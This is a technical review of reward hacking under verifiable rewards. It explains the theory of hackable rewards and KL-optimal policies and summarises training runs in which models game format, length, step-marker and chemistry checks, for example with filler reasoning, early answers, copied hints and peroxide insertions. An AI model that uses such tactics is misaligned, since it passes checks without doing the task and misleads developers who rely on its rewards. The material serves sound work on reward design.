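Two rewards are *hackable* if moving from some policy π′ to another policy π raises the trained reward and lowers the intended one. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*. A pair that ties under either reward doesn't count.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean or skip each of three rooms, whose owner values each clean room at 1. A reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, with nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable because the robot can earn more only by cleaning at least one more rewarded room, which makes up for skipping the kitchen. A reward for the attic alone is hackable because the robot earns more by cleaning only the attic than by cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which the owner would prefer.

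However, the unhackable reward becomes hackable if the robot can act randomly. For example, one policy might always clean only the attic, while another cleans both the attic and the kitchen 90% of the time and nothing otherwise. The first policy earns more reward on average (1 versus 0.9) but delivers less value (1 versus 1.8).

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Their theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set (roughly, one with volume in the space of action probabilities). If two rewards are unhackable with respect to each other on such a set, they must rank all its policies identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same average score. The result still holds when the set is restricted to policies that score nearly the maximum, or to policies that are nearly deterministic.

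Suppose a program that returns 0 or 1 gives a 1 to two outputs, one good and one worthless. A policy that always writes the worthless output has an average reward of 1. A policy that writes the good one 99% of the time and otherwise fails has an average reward of 0.99, although it is far more useful. A yes-or-no check is therefore unhackable over all possible policies only if all passing outputs are equally good, all failing outputs are equally bad, and passing outputs are better than failing ones. A test for tags or gaps is far from meeting these conditions.

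Strictly speaking, the theorem does not cover the policies that one neural network can represent, because they have no volume in the space of all policies. In text generation, every possible beginning of a text is a separate state with its own next-token probabilities, and there are vastly more of these states than a network has weights. Skalse and colleagues give examples of infinite sets without volume where the theorem's conclusion holds and others where it fails. But a language model can easily approximate the two policies in the previous paragraph, so this gap in the theorem gives developers little protection.

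For a finite set of policies, the same paper proves that some useful unhackable reward always exists, one that turns some of the intended preferences into ties. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof also requires that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, not all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies always lie on one line, so the theorem does not cover that case. With only two policies, a reward can match the intended ranking, reverse it or rank the two equally, and none of these is the kind of reward described in the theorem. Even when corrected, the theorem does not show that a developer's own reward is unhackable.

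The definition is also strict because a reward counts as hackable if a bad pair of policies exists, however unlikely training is to move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls their requirement for an unhackable reward too restrictive. It argues that a definition should cover only rewards that were initially reasonable stand-ins, and should set a level of intended reward below which hacking has occurred.

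### When training raises the reward and lowers correctness

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study the path training takes. They assume that the checker never rejects a correct output, so its only errors are false positives, which they call hacks. They also idealize training so that the policy follows the exact gradient of the reward in infinitely small steps.

Let p be the probability that the checker accepts an output, which is also the average reward. Let q be the share of accepted outputs that are hacks. The probability of a correct output is then p(1 − q). Proposition 3.1 says that training passes through an earlier and a later policy, with the later one higher in reward and lower in correctness, if and only if at some moment

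```
p · (dq/dt)  >  (1 − q) · (dp/dt)
```

The left side is the correctness lost because hacks make up more of what the checker accepts, and the right side is the correctness gained because it accepts more outputs. The inequality comes from differentiating p(1 − q) and holds exactly when correctness is falling. The last step of the proof is that, under exact gradient ascent, the policy stops moving when the gradient of the reward is zero, so correctness can fall only while the reward is rising.

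Suppose acceptance rises from 70% to 80% while the hacked share of accepted outputs rises from 50% to 60%. Correctness falls from 35% to 32%, even though the reward has improved. If the hacked share had risen only to 55%, correctness would have reached 36%. Correctness can therefore improve while the hacked share grows, as long as acceptance grows fast enough.

A second proposition splits the growth of the hacked share into two effects. *Hack bias* arises because hacks contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share, and it is never negative. *Leakage* is positive if the changes that make correct outputs more likely than rejected ones also favor hacks over correct outputs, and negative if they favor correct outputs over hacks. Moya and colleagues varied the initial hacked share in a small simulated task where they could compute both effects exactly. Acceptance started at two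 thirds and leakage at −1.

| Initial hacked share | Initial hack bias | Sum with leakage | Correctness during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | −0.6 | rose |
| 30% | 1.2 | +0.2 | rose, then fell |
| 50% | 2.0 | +1.0 | fell throughout |

In the middle row, correct outputs were more than twice as common as hacks at the start, yet correctness eventually fell, so an initial majority of correct outputs does not guarantee that training will preserve correctness. The results also depend on which features the outputs share, which inspecting the reward function does not reveal.

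The training record also cannot show whether the outputs a checker accepts are correct. Moya and colleagues imagine two worlds with the same checker, one in which every accepted output is correct and one in which some are hacks. The prompts, outputs, rewards and updates are the same in both worlds, so a monitor with access only to these cannot distinguish them. Knowledge of the task can, as can audits that reveal whether some accepted outputs are correct. Moya and colleagues use such audits to correct the training.

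### The policy that a KL penalty leads to

Many training runs include a KL penalty, which changes the policy that training aims for. For one prompt, the penalized objective is

```
maximize   Σ π(y) r(y)  −  β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )
subject to Σ π(y) = 1
```

The sums run over all possible outputs y, r(y) is the reward, and π_ref is the reference policy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the solution. It adds a multiplier λ for the constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

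```
r(y) − β ( log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0
```

Solving for π(y) gives the optimal policy:

```
π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z
```

Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that this solution is unique. The optimal policy takes the reference policy's probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that depends only on the reward, and rescales them. For any two outputs a and b, the odds are

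```
π*(a) / π*(b) = ( π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ) · exp( ( r(a) − r(b) ) / β )
```

If both outputs pass a yes-or-no check, their rewards are equal and the exponential is 1. Passing outputs therefore keep the same odds relative to each other as in the reference policy, however good or bad they are.

Suppose the reward is 1 if a response uses the required tags and 0 otherwise. The reference policy gives a good answer in tags 2% of the time, empty text in tags 6% of the time, and a good answer without tags the other 92% of the time. The table shows the optimal policy for several values of β, where a smaller β means a weaker penalty.

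| β | Good, passes | Empty, passes | Good, fails | All good answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 2% | 6% | 92% | 94% |
| 1 | 5% | 14% | 81% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 29% | 61% | 71% |
| 0.25 | 21% | 62% | 17% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 75% | under 0.1% | 25% |
| Approaching 0 | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% |

At β = 0.5, the factor for passing outputs is exp(2), or about 7.4. The weights become 14.8, 44.3 and 92, and dividing each by their sum gives the shares in the table. As β approaches 0, the share of failing outputs approaches zero, and the passing outputs keep their ratio of 2 to 6. In that limit, the share of good answers falls from 94% to 25%, while the reward rises from 0.08 to 1.

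Empty answers end up in the majority because the model was already three times as likely to pass with an empty answer as with a good one. The model doesn't need to search for a loophole for this to happen. If the 2% and the 6% were swapped, the same reward would lead to 75% good answers.

The harm in the example comes from false negatives as well as false positives, because out of every 100 answers the check rejects 92 that are good. If those 92 had been bad, the same training would have raised the share of good answers from 2% to 25%. More generally, correctness cannot fall under the optimal policy when the checker rejects no good outputs, because passing outputs become more common and the hacked share at each prompt stays the same. The decline in Proposition 3.1 requires the hacked share to change, but under the formula it stays fixed for a single prompt. A format check makes both kinds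 of error, since it rejects good answers in the wrong layout and accepts bad ones in the right layout.

If two passing outputs differ slightly in a graded term, their odds do change. In the constructed example for ActivityEditor, a retired person's day at home scored 0.022 more than an afternoon shopping trip. The optimal policy multiplies the odds in favor of staying at home by 1.7 when β = 0.04 and by about 3.6 billion when β = 0.001.

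These figures apply the penalty to raw rewards, whereas GRPO first rescales rewards within each group. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the optimal policy for GRPO with a yes-or-no reward. This policy depends on each output only through its reward and its reference probability, so passing outputs still keep their relative odds. Mroueh also proves that repeating the procedure leads to a higher success rate than the reference policy's. Success means passing the checker, so the empty answers in the example above would count as successes.

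The optimal policy can also have little variety. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* reports that when the penalty is weak and rewards are equal, the objective's target tends to concentrate on few outputs. The policy can therefore collapse even when the optimization works perfectly. This can happen, for example, when one passing output is much more likely than the others under the reference policy, because the formula makes it much more likely under the optimal policy too.

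### Where the calculation stops

The formula describes the best of all possible policies, which real training may never reach, partly because training learns only from the outputs it samples. In the example, eight rollouts per prompt have a 15% chance of including at least one good tagged answer and a 39% chance of including at least one empty one. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) show in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that with K rollouts per prompt, outputs much rarer than one in K mostly go unsampled and lose probability as other outputs gain it.

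Their analysis also leaves out the KL penalty, and without it the odds among passing outputs do not stay fixed. For two passing outputs y₁ and y₂, they derive the expected change in the log-odds after one update:

```
expected change in log( π(y₁) / π(y₂) )  =  η · A⁺ · K · ( π(y₁) − π(y₂) )
```

Here η is the learning rate and A⁺ is the advantage that passing outputs share. If y₁ is already more likely, the change is positive, so the gap widens and the next update is larger. Moya and colleagues find the same tendency without sampling noise, using exact gradients in a toy policy with three options (correct, hack and rejected), each with its own adjustable score.

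Following the toy policy from its starting point of 2%, 6% and 92% shows how far it departs from the KL optimum. In this calculation, every failing output is bad, so the checker makes no false negatives.

| Outputs that pass | Good, passes | Empty, passes | Empty share of passing outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (start) | 2.0% | 6.0% | 75% |
| 50% | 5.9% | 44.1% | 88% |
| 90% | 4.2% | 85.8% | 95% |
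| 99% | 1.5% | 97.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of good answers triples at first and then falls below its starting level, while the reward keeps rising throughout, as in Proposition 3.1. Under the KL formula, a policy that passed the check 99% of the time would still give good answers about a quarter of the time. A real language model does not have a separate score for each kind of output, so its rates will differ.

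One training run shows a drift of similar size. Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model, to replace six digits according to a rule and give the resulting 12 digits. The checker tested only the last two. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint was a hack. After 20 rounds of GRPO without a KL penalty, the share of test outputs that the checker accepted had risen from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2%. Hacks rose from 56.2% of accepted outputs to 97.8%. If they had stayed at their initial share, 44% or so of outputs would have been correct at the end. The pattern was the same in all five repetitions. However, the researchers had first fine-tuned the model on examples that included copied hints, so the run shows how training amplifies an existing habit but is little evidence of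 whether a model would discover one.

A KL penalty counteracts this drift, but a weak one guarantees little. For a policy that starts at the reference and follows the exact gradient, Moya and colleagues derive limits that combine into

```
| p_H − p_H,ref |  ≤  √( (1 − p₀) / (2β) )
```

Here p_H is the probability of a hack, p_H,ref is its value in the reference policy, and p₀ is the initial acceptance rate. In the example p₀ is 8%, so the right side is below 1 only when β exceeds 0.46. With a weaker penalty the bound is useless, because no probability can change by more than 1. *DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04, although on rescaled rewards.

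Experiments are consistent with this. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) found that models became less likely to solve a problem at least once in k attempts, whether they were trained with the usual KL penalty or with none. A *forward* KL penalty, which averages over the reference policy's outputs instead of the trained policy's, preserved several styles of solution. But *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that even with this penalty, if one strategy earns at least Δ more than every other, the others' combined share is at most β(1 − ν)/Δ, where ν is the first strategy's share in the reference policy. With β = 0.04, Δ = 0.5 and ν = 0.06, the alternatives keep at most 7.5%.

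Practice also departs from the formula when the reward saturates. Lochab and colleagues show that once every output passes, the reward is at its maximum whether the policy spreads its probability over many passing outputs or puts it all on one. The reward then does not push the policy back toward a better mix. Groups with an occasional failure still produce updates, and in these groups the most common kind of passing output receives the largest total push. Updates from other prompts can also shift the mix because they change the same weights. Without a KL penalty, nothing in the objective restores the original odds.

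## Reports from training runs: answer tags, length limits and step counts

Theory can predict which passing outputs will become more common, but not what they will look like. Developers have described some that they found by accident. Several of these reports date from early 2025, when small teams copied the rewards of *DeepSeek-R1*. The teams asked the model to put its reasoning inside think tags and its answer inside another pair of tags. A program can easily find the tags, but it can't easily test whether the text inside the think tags is real reasoning or whether the answer depends on it.

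### Ways around the tags in logic puzzles

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, an open seven-billion-parameter model, on fewer than 5,000 generated puzzles. In each puzzle, the model must work out which people on an island are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. Every puzzle has exactly one answer, so the answer check was reliable. The layout check, which used regular expressions (text search patterns) to find the two pairs of tags, was weaker.

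Under an early version of this check, the researchers repeatedly saw outputs that they regarded as reward hacking:

- an answer with no reasoning section
- reasoning placed inside the answer tags
- repeated guesses without proper reasoning
- irrelevant nonsense alongside the answer
- a correct answer arranged so that the program could not extract it
- a return to reasoning after the answer
- the question repeated, or a phrase such as "thinking process here", in place of reasoning

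The last item is the clearest exploit, because a check for tags accepts filler as readily as reasoning. The model may have picked up the filler from its instructions, which showed the layout with the words "reasoning process here" between the think tags. Guessing is rewarded only occasionally, since a random guess is right one time in eight with three people and one time in 128 with seven. A correct answer that the program cannot extract is a false negative and gets no reward, so the list includes ordinary failures as well as exploits.

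Xie and colleagues found these outputs by monitoring the model throughout training and tightened the rules in response. Each tag had to appear exactly once, in the right order, the reasoning had to be genuine, and the answer had to be extractable. They also recommend ending the prompt with the opening think tag, so the model starts inside the reasoning section. The final reward was 1 point for correct layout and −1 otherwise, plus 2 points for a fully correct answer, −1.5 for a wrong one or −2 for a missing or unreadable one.

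Xie and colleagues call the result "nearly unhackable". Average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight people rose from 0.19 to 0.89, so the final reward taught the task. But the paper doesn't report how often the seven behaviors occurred before or after the change, or explain how a program established that reasoning was genuine. Code can count tags and check their order, but a regular expression can reject only the kinds of filler its author expected.

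### Early answers to medical questions

Stricter rules appeared to be enough in *Logic-RL*, but Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had less success with a similar problem in *Med-RLVR*. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, using proximal policy optimization with a KL penalty. The reward was −1 for an invalid layout, and otherwise 0 for the wrong option letter and 1 for the right one.

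The researchers compared outputs from successive stages of training. The model first ignored the layout, then followed it at length, and then concisely. The reasoning section then became much shorter and began to give the answer before the explanation, for example by opening with "The correct answer is C". Later, the model moved its step-by-step reasoning in front of the opening think tag. In one such output, it discussed the options before the tag, wrote only "Obstruction of the cystic duct" in the reasoning section, and answered E. By the final stage, most reasoning had returned to its section, although some outputs still showed the earlier behavior.

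Zhang and colleagues tried to penalize early answers, but the model switched to other wordings. They saw similar patterns in the larger Qwen2.5-7B. When they penalized wrong answers, accuracy fell slightly and early answers became more common. They suggested starting from a more capable model, or one that had already had supervised fine-tuning, but left both for later work.

A correct letter earned 1 point whether the reasoning section contained a full argument or a single phrase, so the reward did not favor early answers. The paper's tentative explanation is that the listed options narrow the choice so much that the model can often be right without reasoning first. The training objective may also have contributed. As written in the paper, it averages over the tokens of an output, which reinforces each token of a short correct output more than each token of a long one. The paper does not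 test either explanation.

The trained model matched supervised fine-tuning on exam questions and beat it by about eight percentage points on health questions from another benchmark. Any loss was in the reasoning section, not the answers. A doctor might read that section to see how the model reached its conclusion, but an explanation written after the answer may only justify a choice the model has already made.

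### Penalties for both behaviors

Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, designed a penalty for each of the behaviors in *Med-RLVR*:

```
R = 1.0 · R_binary − 0.5 · P_answer − 0.3 · P_structural
```

`R_binary` is 1 for a correct answer in the correct format, 0 for a wrong answer in the correct format, and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. The paper's formula does not cover a correct answer in the wrong format. `P_structural` is a fixed penalty applied when the text before the opening think tag exceeds a set number of words.

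`P_answer` is less simple because it relies on a learned sentence-embedding model, a neural network that gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers. The model is used to compare the whole reasoning section with phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold, it becomes the penalty. This check may miss some of the outputs that Zhang and colleagues described, because a long explanation after an early answer would make the whole section less similar to a short phrase.

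The experiments used Llama 3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with 1,000 training and 200 test questions from each of two sources. The table shows the share of responses that Tarek and Beheshti counted as hacking.

| Model and test questions | Original model | Fine-tuned, no penalties | Fine-tuned, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical exam | 60% | 23% | 5% |
| Qwen, other health questions | 57% | 45% | 20% |
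| Llama, medical exam | 3% | 11% | 6% |
| Llama, other health questions | 30% | 32% | 36% |

The penalties clearly reduced the rate for Qwen, and its exam accuracy rose from 34% to 40%. The Llama results are mixed. On the other health questions, Llama's rate rose by four points, which is only eight responses out of 200 and could be chance, and its accuracy fell from 20% to 15%.

The measured rate also has a more basic weakness, because it comes from the same two detectors that the penalties use. An early answer in unusual words escapes both the penalty and the count, and Zhang and colleagues saw such rewording when they tried a penalty. In a separate test of different thresholds, 13% of responses from the model without penalties had too much text before the tag, but at most 1% triggered the early-answer detector. With the penalties, these rates were 2% and zero, so almost all of the improvement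 was in where the model put its text.

Tarek and Beheshti also asked 15 people to compare responses. The raters chose the penalized Llama model's responses more than five times as often as the original's, but the original had not been fine-tuned, so the preference may have little to do with the penalties.

### A length target and a résumé score

Rewarding length alone can fail before the model finds any output that scores well. *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, an undated blog post, describes an attempt to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts in 20 characters. The code came almost entirely from a tutorial by the software company Hugging Face, and the reward was one line:

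```
reward = −|20 − number of characters|
```

Any 20 characters earn the maximum reward of 0, whether or not they summarize anything. The model did not find this loophole and instead filled its limit of 256 tokens with random numbers. At 256 characters, that output earns −236, while an ordinary sentence of 100 characters would have earned −80. Because the model collapsed into a low-scoring output, this doesn't fit the usual definition of reward hacking.

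The numbers may still have scored better under the rule than earlier responses. The reward is based on characters, but the limit is set in tokens, and an English token averages about four characters. An English response that ran to the limit would score around −1,000. If most early responses were that long, switching to single digits would have raised the reward sharply without the model learning to stop.

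The author noticed the failure in the logged outputs and in the reward curves, which flattened within the first 1% of the data. All eight responses to a prompt had the same length, so every advantage was zero and only the KL penalty (β = 0.001) still affected the model. The author suggests remedies including a larger model, a lower token limit, a stronger KL penalty and a language-model judge that penalizes incoherent text, but reports no run with any of them.

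In the résumé case, described in *A Mathematical Framework for Custom Reward Functions in Job Application Evaluation* (2025), Jain, Singhvi and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen2 model to give each job applicant a score and a verdict of selected or rejected. Early versions of the reward penalized errors heavily, and the developers blamed the size of these penalties for making the model too negative about candidates. The paper doesn't give the early penalties, an example output or the rate of wrong rejections.

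The final reward gave the verdict a weight of 40%, with 2 points for a correct selection, 0 for a correct rejection, −1 for a wrong selection and −2 for a wrong rejection. The numerical score, the match of skills and the assessment of experience had 20% each. Jain and colleagues also lowered the learning rate, limited training to 337 steps and set β to 0.1, so it is unclear which change solved the problem. It is also unclear why harsher penalties had caused it. For any one applicant, a verdict is either right or wrong, so GRPO's normalization would cancel the size of the penalty if the verdict were the only criterion. The size matters only relative to the other three criteria.

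Accuracy on 104 synthetic test cases rose from 89.4% after supervised fine-tuning to 91.4% after GRPO, a difference of two cases. The published precision and recall imply that GRPO removed the only two wrong selections and left nine wrong rejections of qualified candidates, which are errors in the same direction as the original fault.

### Rewards for step markers and longer reasoning

Some developers try to prevent empty reasoning by rewarding signs of it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints a short example for mathematics. Its program adds up three amounts:

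```
0.2  if the output contains "Step" or "Therefore"
0.3  if the program can extract a final answer
1.0  if that answer equals the recorded answer
```

The output "Therefore. Answer: 7" earns 0.5 even if 7 is wrong. A solution that mentions someone called Stephen also earns the 0.2, because the code searches for the letters "step" anywhere in the text, even inside another word.

Counting the markers doesn't solve this. *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) gives 0.4 points for one or two marked calculation steps in the reasoning section, 0.7 for three or four, and 1 for five or more. The points for steps and tags make up 3.5 of the 7.5 available, and neither depends on the answer. When every rollout in a group is correct and has the right tags, only the number of markers determines the advantages, so training favors a solution with five marked steps over an equally correct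 one with two.

A minimum length is just as easy to satisfy. In *Logos*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to design molecules and rewarded it when its reasoning exceeded a threshold length (100 in their example). Any sufficiently long text qualifies, although a separate term penalizes excessive length. They acknowledge that they did not measure the quality of the reasoning directly. The gaps in these three rewards are evident from their definitions, but none of the three works reports that a model exploited them.

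Pradipta's bachelor's thesis, *Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards*, compared three rewards for Qwen2.5-1.5B on grade-school mathematics, with five training runs each. A reward for accuracy and format alone led to 48.4% correct answers. Two rewards that added terms for length and for avoiding repetition led to 22.8% and 29.9%. One of these also rewarded up to three markers such as "Step 1:" or "First". The simple reward produced step-by-step reasoning in 64.9% of outputs, although it had no term for it.

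Pradipta attributes the lower scores to unstable training and reward hacking caused by conflicting objectives. The length term could have contributed, because it gave longer wrong answers more points, up to a cap. When every answer in a group is wrong, the accuracy term is the same for all of them, so length and repetition would determine what the model learned. However, the more complex rewards also cut the format weight from 0.2 to 0.05, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the added terms.

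In other experiments, some added terms helped. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) had a language model write 50 reward functions and tested each in a GRPO run on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct that also rewarded tags and correct answers. The best one raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.609 to 0.787 on grade-school problems. The researchers selected it using the same test set, which inflates the score somewhat, but the gain is large. Adding rewards did not always help, and a random set of five reduced F1 to 0.047.

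Pennino, Raimondi and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning to Code*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to solve similar problems by writing programs in Prolog, a logic programming language. With rewards for layout and for running the program successfully, the model's reasoning became shorter. When the prompt included one worked example, the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts fell from 81.4% to 67.2% over 1,500 steps. After the researchers added a point for reasoning between 90 and 130 tokens long, the share at the same step was 85.6%. Filler of the right length would also have earned that point, but it would not have helped the model write a working program, which was also rewarded.

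*Beyond Token Length* (2025) warns that late in training, a penalty on tokens may lead a model to output only the final answer.

### Mathematics training without an answer key

The strongest evidence that crude rewards can be useful comes from an experiment that rewarded models without checking their answers against a key. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained six models with GRPO on mathematics problems. One reward gave 1 point if the output contained a boxed final answer that was valid mathematics, whether or not it was correct. Another added up to 1 point for length, peaking at half the permitted length and falling beyond it. A baseline used the correct answers.

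The table gives the average score on three mathematics benchmarks. The last column is the improvement from format and length divided by the improvement from true answers.

| Model | Before | True answers | Format only | Format and length | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 | 103% |
| Qwen-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 | 123% |
| Qwen-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 78% |
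| Llama3.1-8B variant | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 105% |
| Mistral-7B variant | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 | 88% |

The paper's claim of more than 90% refers to final scores, which include what each model could already do. For gains alone, the range is 78% to 123%, which is still high for a reward computed without the correct answers. Small test sets exaggerate some differences. Qwen-Math-7B's lead of 3.8 points over the baseline includes 2.2 points from solving two more of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. The pattern also held on three benchmarks that the researchers considered uncontaminated by the model's earlier training data. On these, the same model averaged 5.2 before training, 16.3 after training with true answers and 18.8 after training with format and length.

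Xin and colleagues attribute this to early training mostly teaching format. Qwen-Math-7B could already solve most of the problems, but it often repeated itself or failed to end with one valid boxed answer. About 85% of the improvement came in the first 15 steps, when the format-only reward and the true answers had nearly the same effect. After that, the format-only model barely improved. Repeated sampling also supports their explanation. Given 64 attempts per problem, the untrained and format-only models each solved 94.0% of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark at least once, and the model trained on true answers solved 94.4%.

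Their figures for single attempts on MATH500 allow a rough check of this account. If an answer in the wrong format always counts as wrong, dividing overall accuracy by the share of correctly formatted responses gives the accuracy among those responses.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Valid format | Correct answer | Correct among valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 61.7% | 71% |
| Format reward | 96.3% | 70.1% | 73% |
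| True answers | 95.0% | 74.0% | 78% |

The format reward mainly increased the number of answers the grader could read and hardly changed their accuracy. The KL formula predicts roughly this, since outputs that pass a yes-or-no check keep their relative odds. Correct answers already outnumbered wrong ones by more than two to one among the outputs that passed, so making such outputs more common helped. Training on true answers also raised the accuracy of readable answers. Some of the gain from the format reward may come only from how answers were graded, because a person could have understood a correct answer outside the box.

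Rewarding layout is therefore fairly safe when a model is right more often in the required layout than overall, but harmful when the easiest way to produce the layout is an empty or careless answer. Xin and colleagues likewise expect limited gains when the base model is weak at the task. The format-only reward achieved 44% of the gain from true answers for the Mistral variant and 59% for the Llama variant, compared with 91% for Qwen-Math-7B.

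How length is rewarded also matters. A long text that ends with any valid number in a box can earn full marks, and the researchers saw some outputs that repeated phrases, possibly to gain length, though overall repetition stayed low. With a different reward, which gave points for correctness and added more for longer responses, 52.9% of responses exceeded the length limit by step 54, and accuracy had dropped.

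### What the reports leave unknown

These reports don't show how often models exploit layout and length rewards. Xie and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Jain and colleagues describe behaviors without counting them, and the Reddit post covers one run. Developers have little reason to publish a report when nothing goes wrong, so the published cases probably overrepresent failures. But developers who watch only the reward may miss exploits. These failures also come from models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Larger models might exploit such rules less because they can do the task, or more because they find loopholes more easily.

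The reports also rarely show what would have happened without the rule. In Tarek and Beheshti's tests, the original Qwen model triggered their detectors in 60% of its responses to exam questions before any training on their reward. A developer who saw only the fine-tuned model's rate of 23% might have blamed the reward for behavior that training had reduced. Xie and colleagues published no comparison run with the early rules, so it is unclear how much of the final accuracy depended on fixing them.

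To separate a rule's effect from a model's existing habits, researchers need to train the same model with and without the rule, then judge the outputs by a measure outside the reward. They have done this for rules such as word limits on open-ended requests.

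## Reports from training runs: molecules, detection boxes and speech

A program can easily check whether a line of text describes a valid molecule, but not whether a chemist could make it. Chemistry has therefore produced some of the clearest reports of outputs that pass every rule but that an expert would reject. The most detailed report concerns ether0, a 24-billion-parameter model that the research organization FutureHouse released in June 2025. Narayanan and colleagues trained it on 640,730 problems in 18 groups of tasks, such as making a molecule more soluble, finding a molecule with a given formula, or proposing a reaction that yields a given product. With few exceptions, the reward is 1 for a properly tagged answer that satisfies the problem and 0 for anything else.

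The model writes its answers in SMILES, a notation that lists a molecule's atoms in order and usually leaves out the hydrogen. Ethanol, for example, is `CCO`, two carbon atoms followed by an oxygen atom.

### Legal molecules that nobody would make

One task is to propose a molecule with the formula C27H37N3O4. The formula belongs to a real molecule, but according to the announcement *ether0* (Narayanan, Braza and colleagues, 2025), the answer only has to contain the right atoms and be plausible. Code can easily count the atoms, and it can also check valence, the number of bonds each atom forms, which is normally four for carbon, two for oxygen and one for hydrogen.

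Many molecules pass both tests and are still useless. `OCCO` and `COOC` both have the formula C2H6O2, and every atom in them has the right number of bonds. The first is ethylene glycol, the main ingredient of antifreeze. The second is dimethyl peroxide, an explosive with a weak bond between its two oxygen atoms. Other structures with valid bond counts contain rings that force bonds into unnatural angles, or combinations of groups that no known reaction would produce.

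Peroxides are also an easy way to correct an oxygen count. Because oxygen forms two bonds, it fits into any existing bond without disturbing the other atoms. If the answer `CCO` is one oxygen short, adding an `O` to make `CCOO` fixes the count but gives an unstable molecule.

Narayanan and colleagues saw their model insert peroxides to reach the required number of oxygen atoms. It also added hydrazines, which contain two nitrogen atoms bonded to each other, to increase solubility. The researchers had tried hand-written rules, machine-learning models and a standard drug-likeness score as tests of plausibility, and found them open to exploits like these. The solubility reward is only partly rule-based because a neural network predicts solubility, so the hydrazines may have exploited that network as well as the plausibility test.

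### A filter built from known molecules

The researchers then replaced these tests with a comparison against molecules that chemists had already made. It works in four steps:

1. The researchers collected molecules from chemical databases and kept those that someone had evidently synthesized, for example because a database listed a laboratory test of the molecule.
2. They cut out the ring systems of these molecules and stored them in a Bloom filter, a compact structure for testing membership.
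3. Around every atom, they took the fragment that extends two bonds in each direction, and stored these fragments in the same way.
4. During training, the program checks valence and makes the same cuts in each proposed molecule. It accepts the molecule only if it finds every ring system and every fragment in the filters.

A Bloom filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To store an item, the program computes several positions from it and sets the bits there to 1. To look up an item, it computes the positions again and answers yes if all of those bits are 1. Stored items always get a yes. A new item gets one only if other items happen to have set all of its bits. With *n* items, *m* bits and *k* positions per item, the probability of this error is about

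```
( 1 − e^(−kn/m) )^k
```

For example, ten bits per item and seven positions give an error rate of 0.8%. This rate matters even less for whole molecules, because an unfamiliar bond usually appears in the fragments around several atoms, and all of these fragments would have to pass the check by mistake.

Hand-written rules block only the problems someone anticipated, so a rule against peroxides does not stop hydrazines. Because the filter works from a list of what is permitted, it also rejects oddities that nobody had thought of. Narayanan and colleagues call the filter essential for getting plausible molecules, and it rejected many answers during training on the formula and completion tasks.

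A list of permitted fragments produces false negatives when chemists make molecules with fragments that aren't on it. The show notes of Latent Space's *Automating Science*, a podcast interview with FutureHouse cofounder Andrew White, describe the loopholes the model found while trying to match atom counts. They also mention that a *Nature* paper proved that year that compounds with six nitrogen atoms are possible. The paper was probably about the synthesis of hexanitrogen, which according to Chemistry World releases more energy per molecule when it breaks down than any other chemical explosive. A drug designer loses nothing if the program rejects hexanitrogen, but the same program would reject a useful molecule with an equally new fragment.

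The filter also accepts some molecules it should reject, because it checks only a small neighborhood of atoms at a time. Two atoms more than four bonds apart never appear in the same fragment. A molecule could therefore have a group at one end that reacts with a group at the other, and still pass if both groups are familiar. The developers also left out molecules' three-dimensional shapes.

The researchers applied the same check when they evaluated the finished model. Ether0 had the highest accuracy on all open-answer tasks, ahead of general-purpose models and four human contractors, who could use drawing software but could not look up molecules. On the tasks with this check, part of ether0's lead may come from practice, because only ether0 had trained against it.

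### Familiar groups in the wrong numbers

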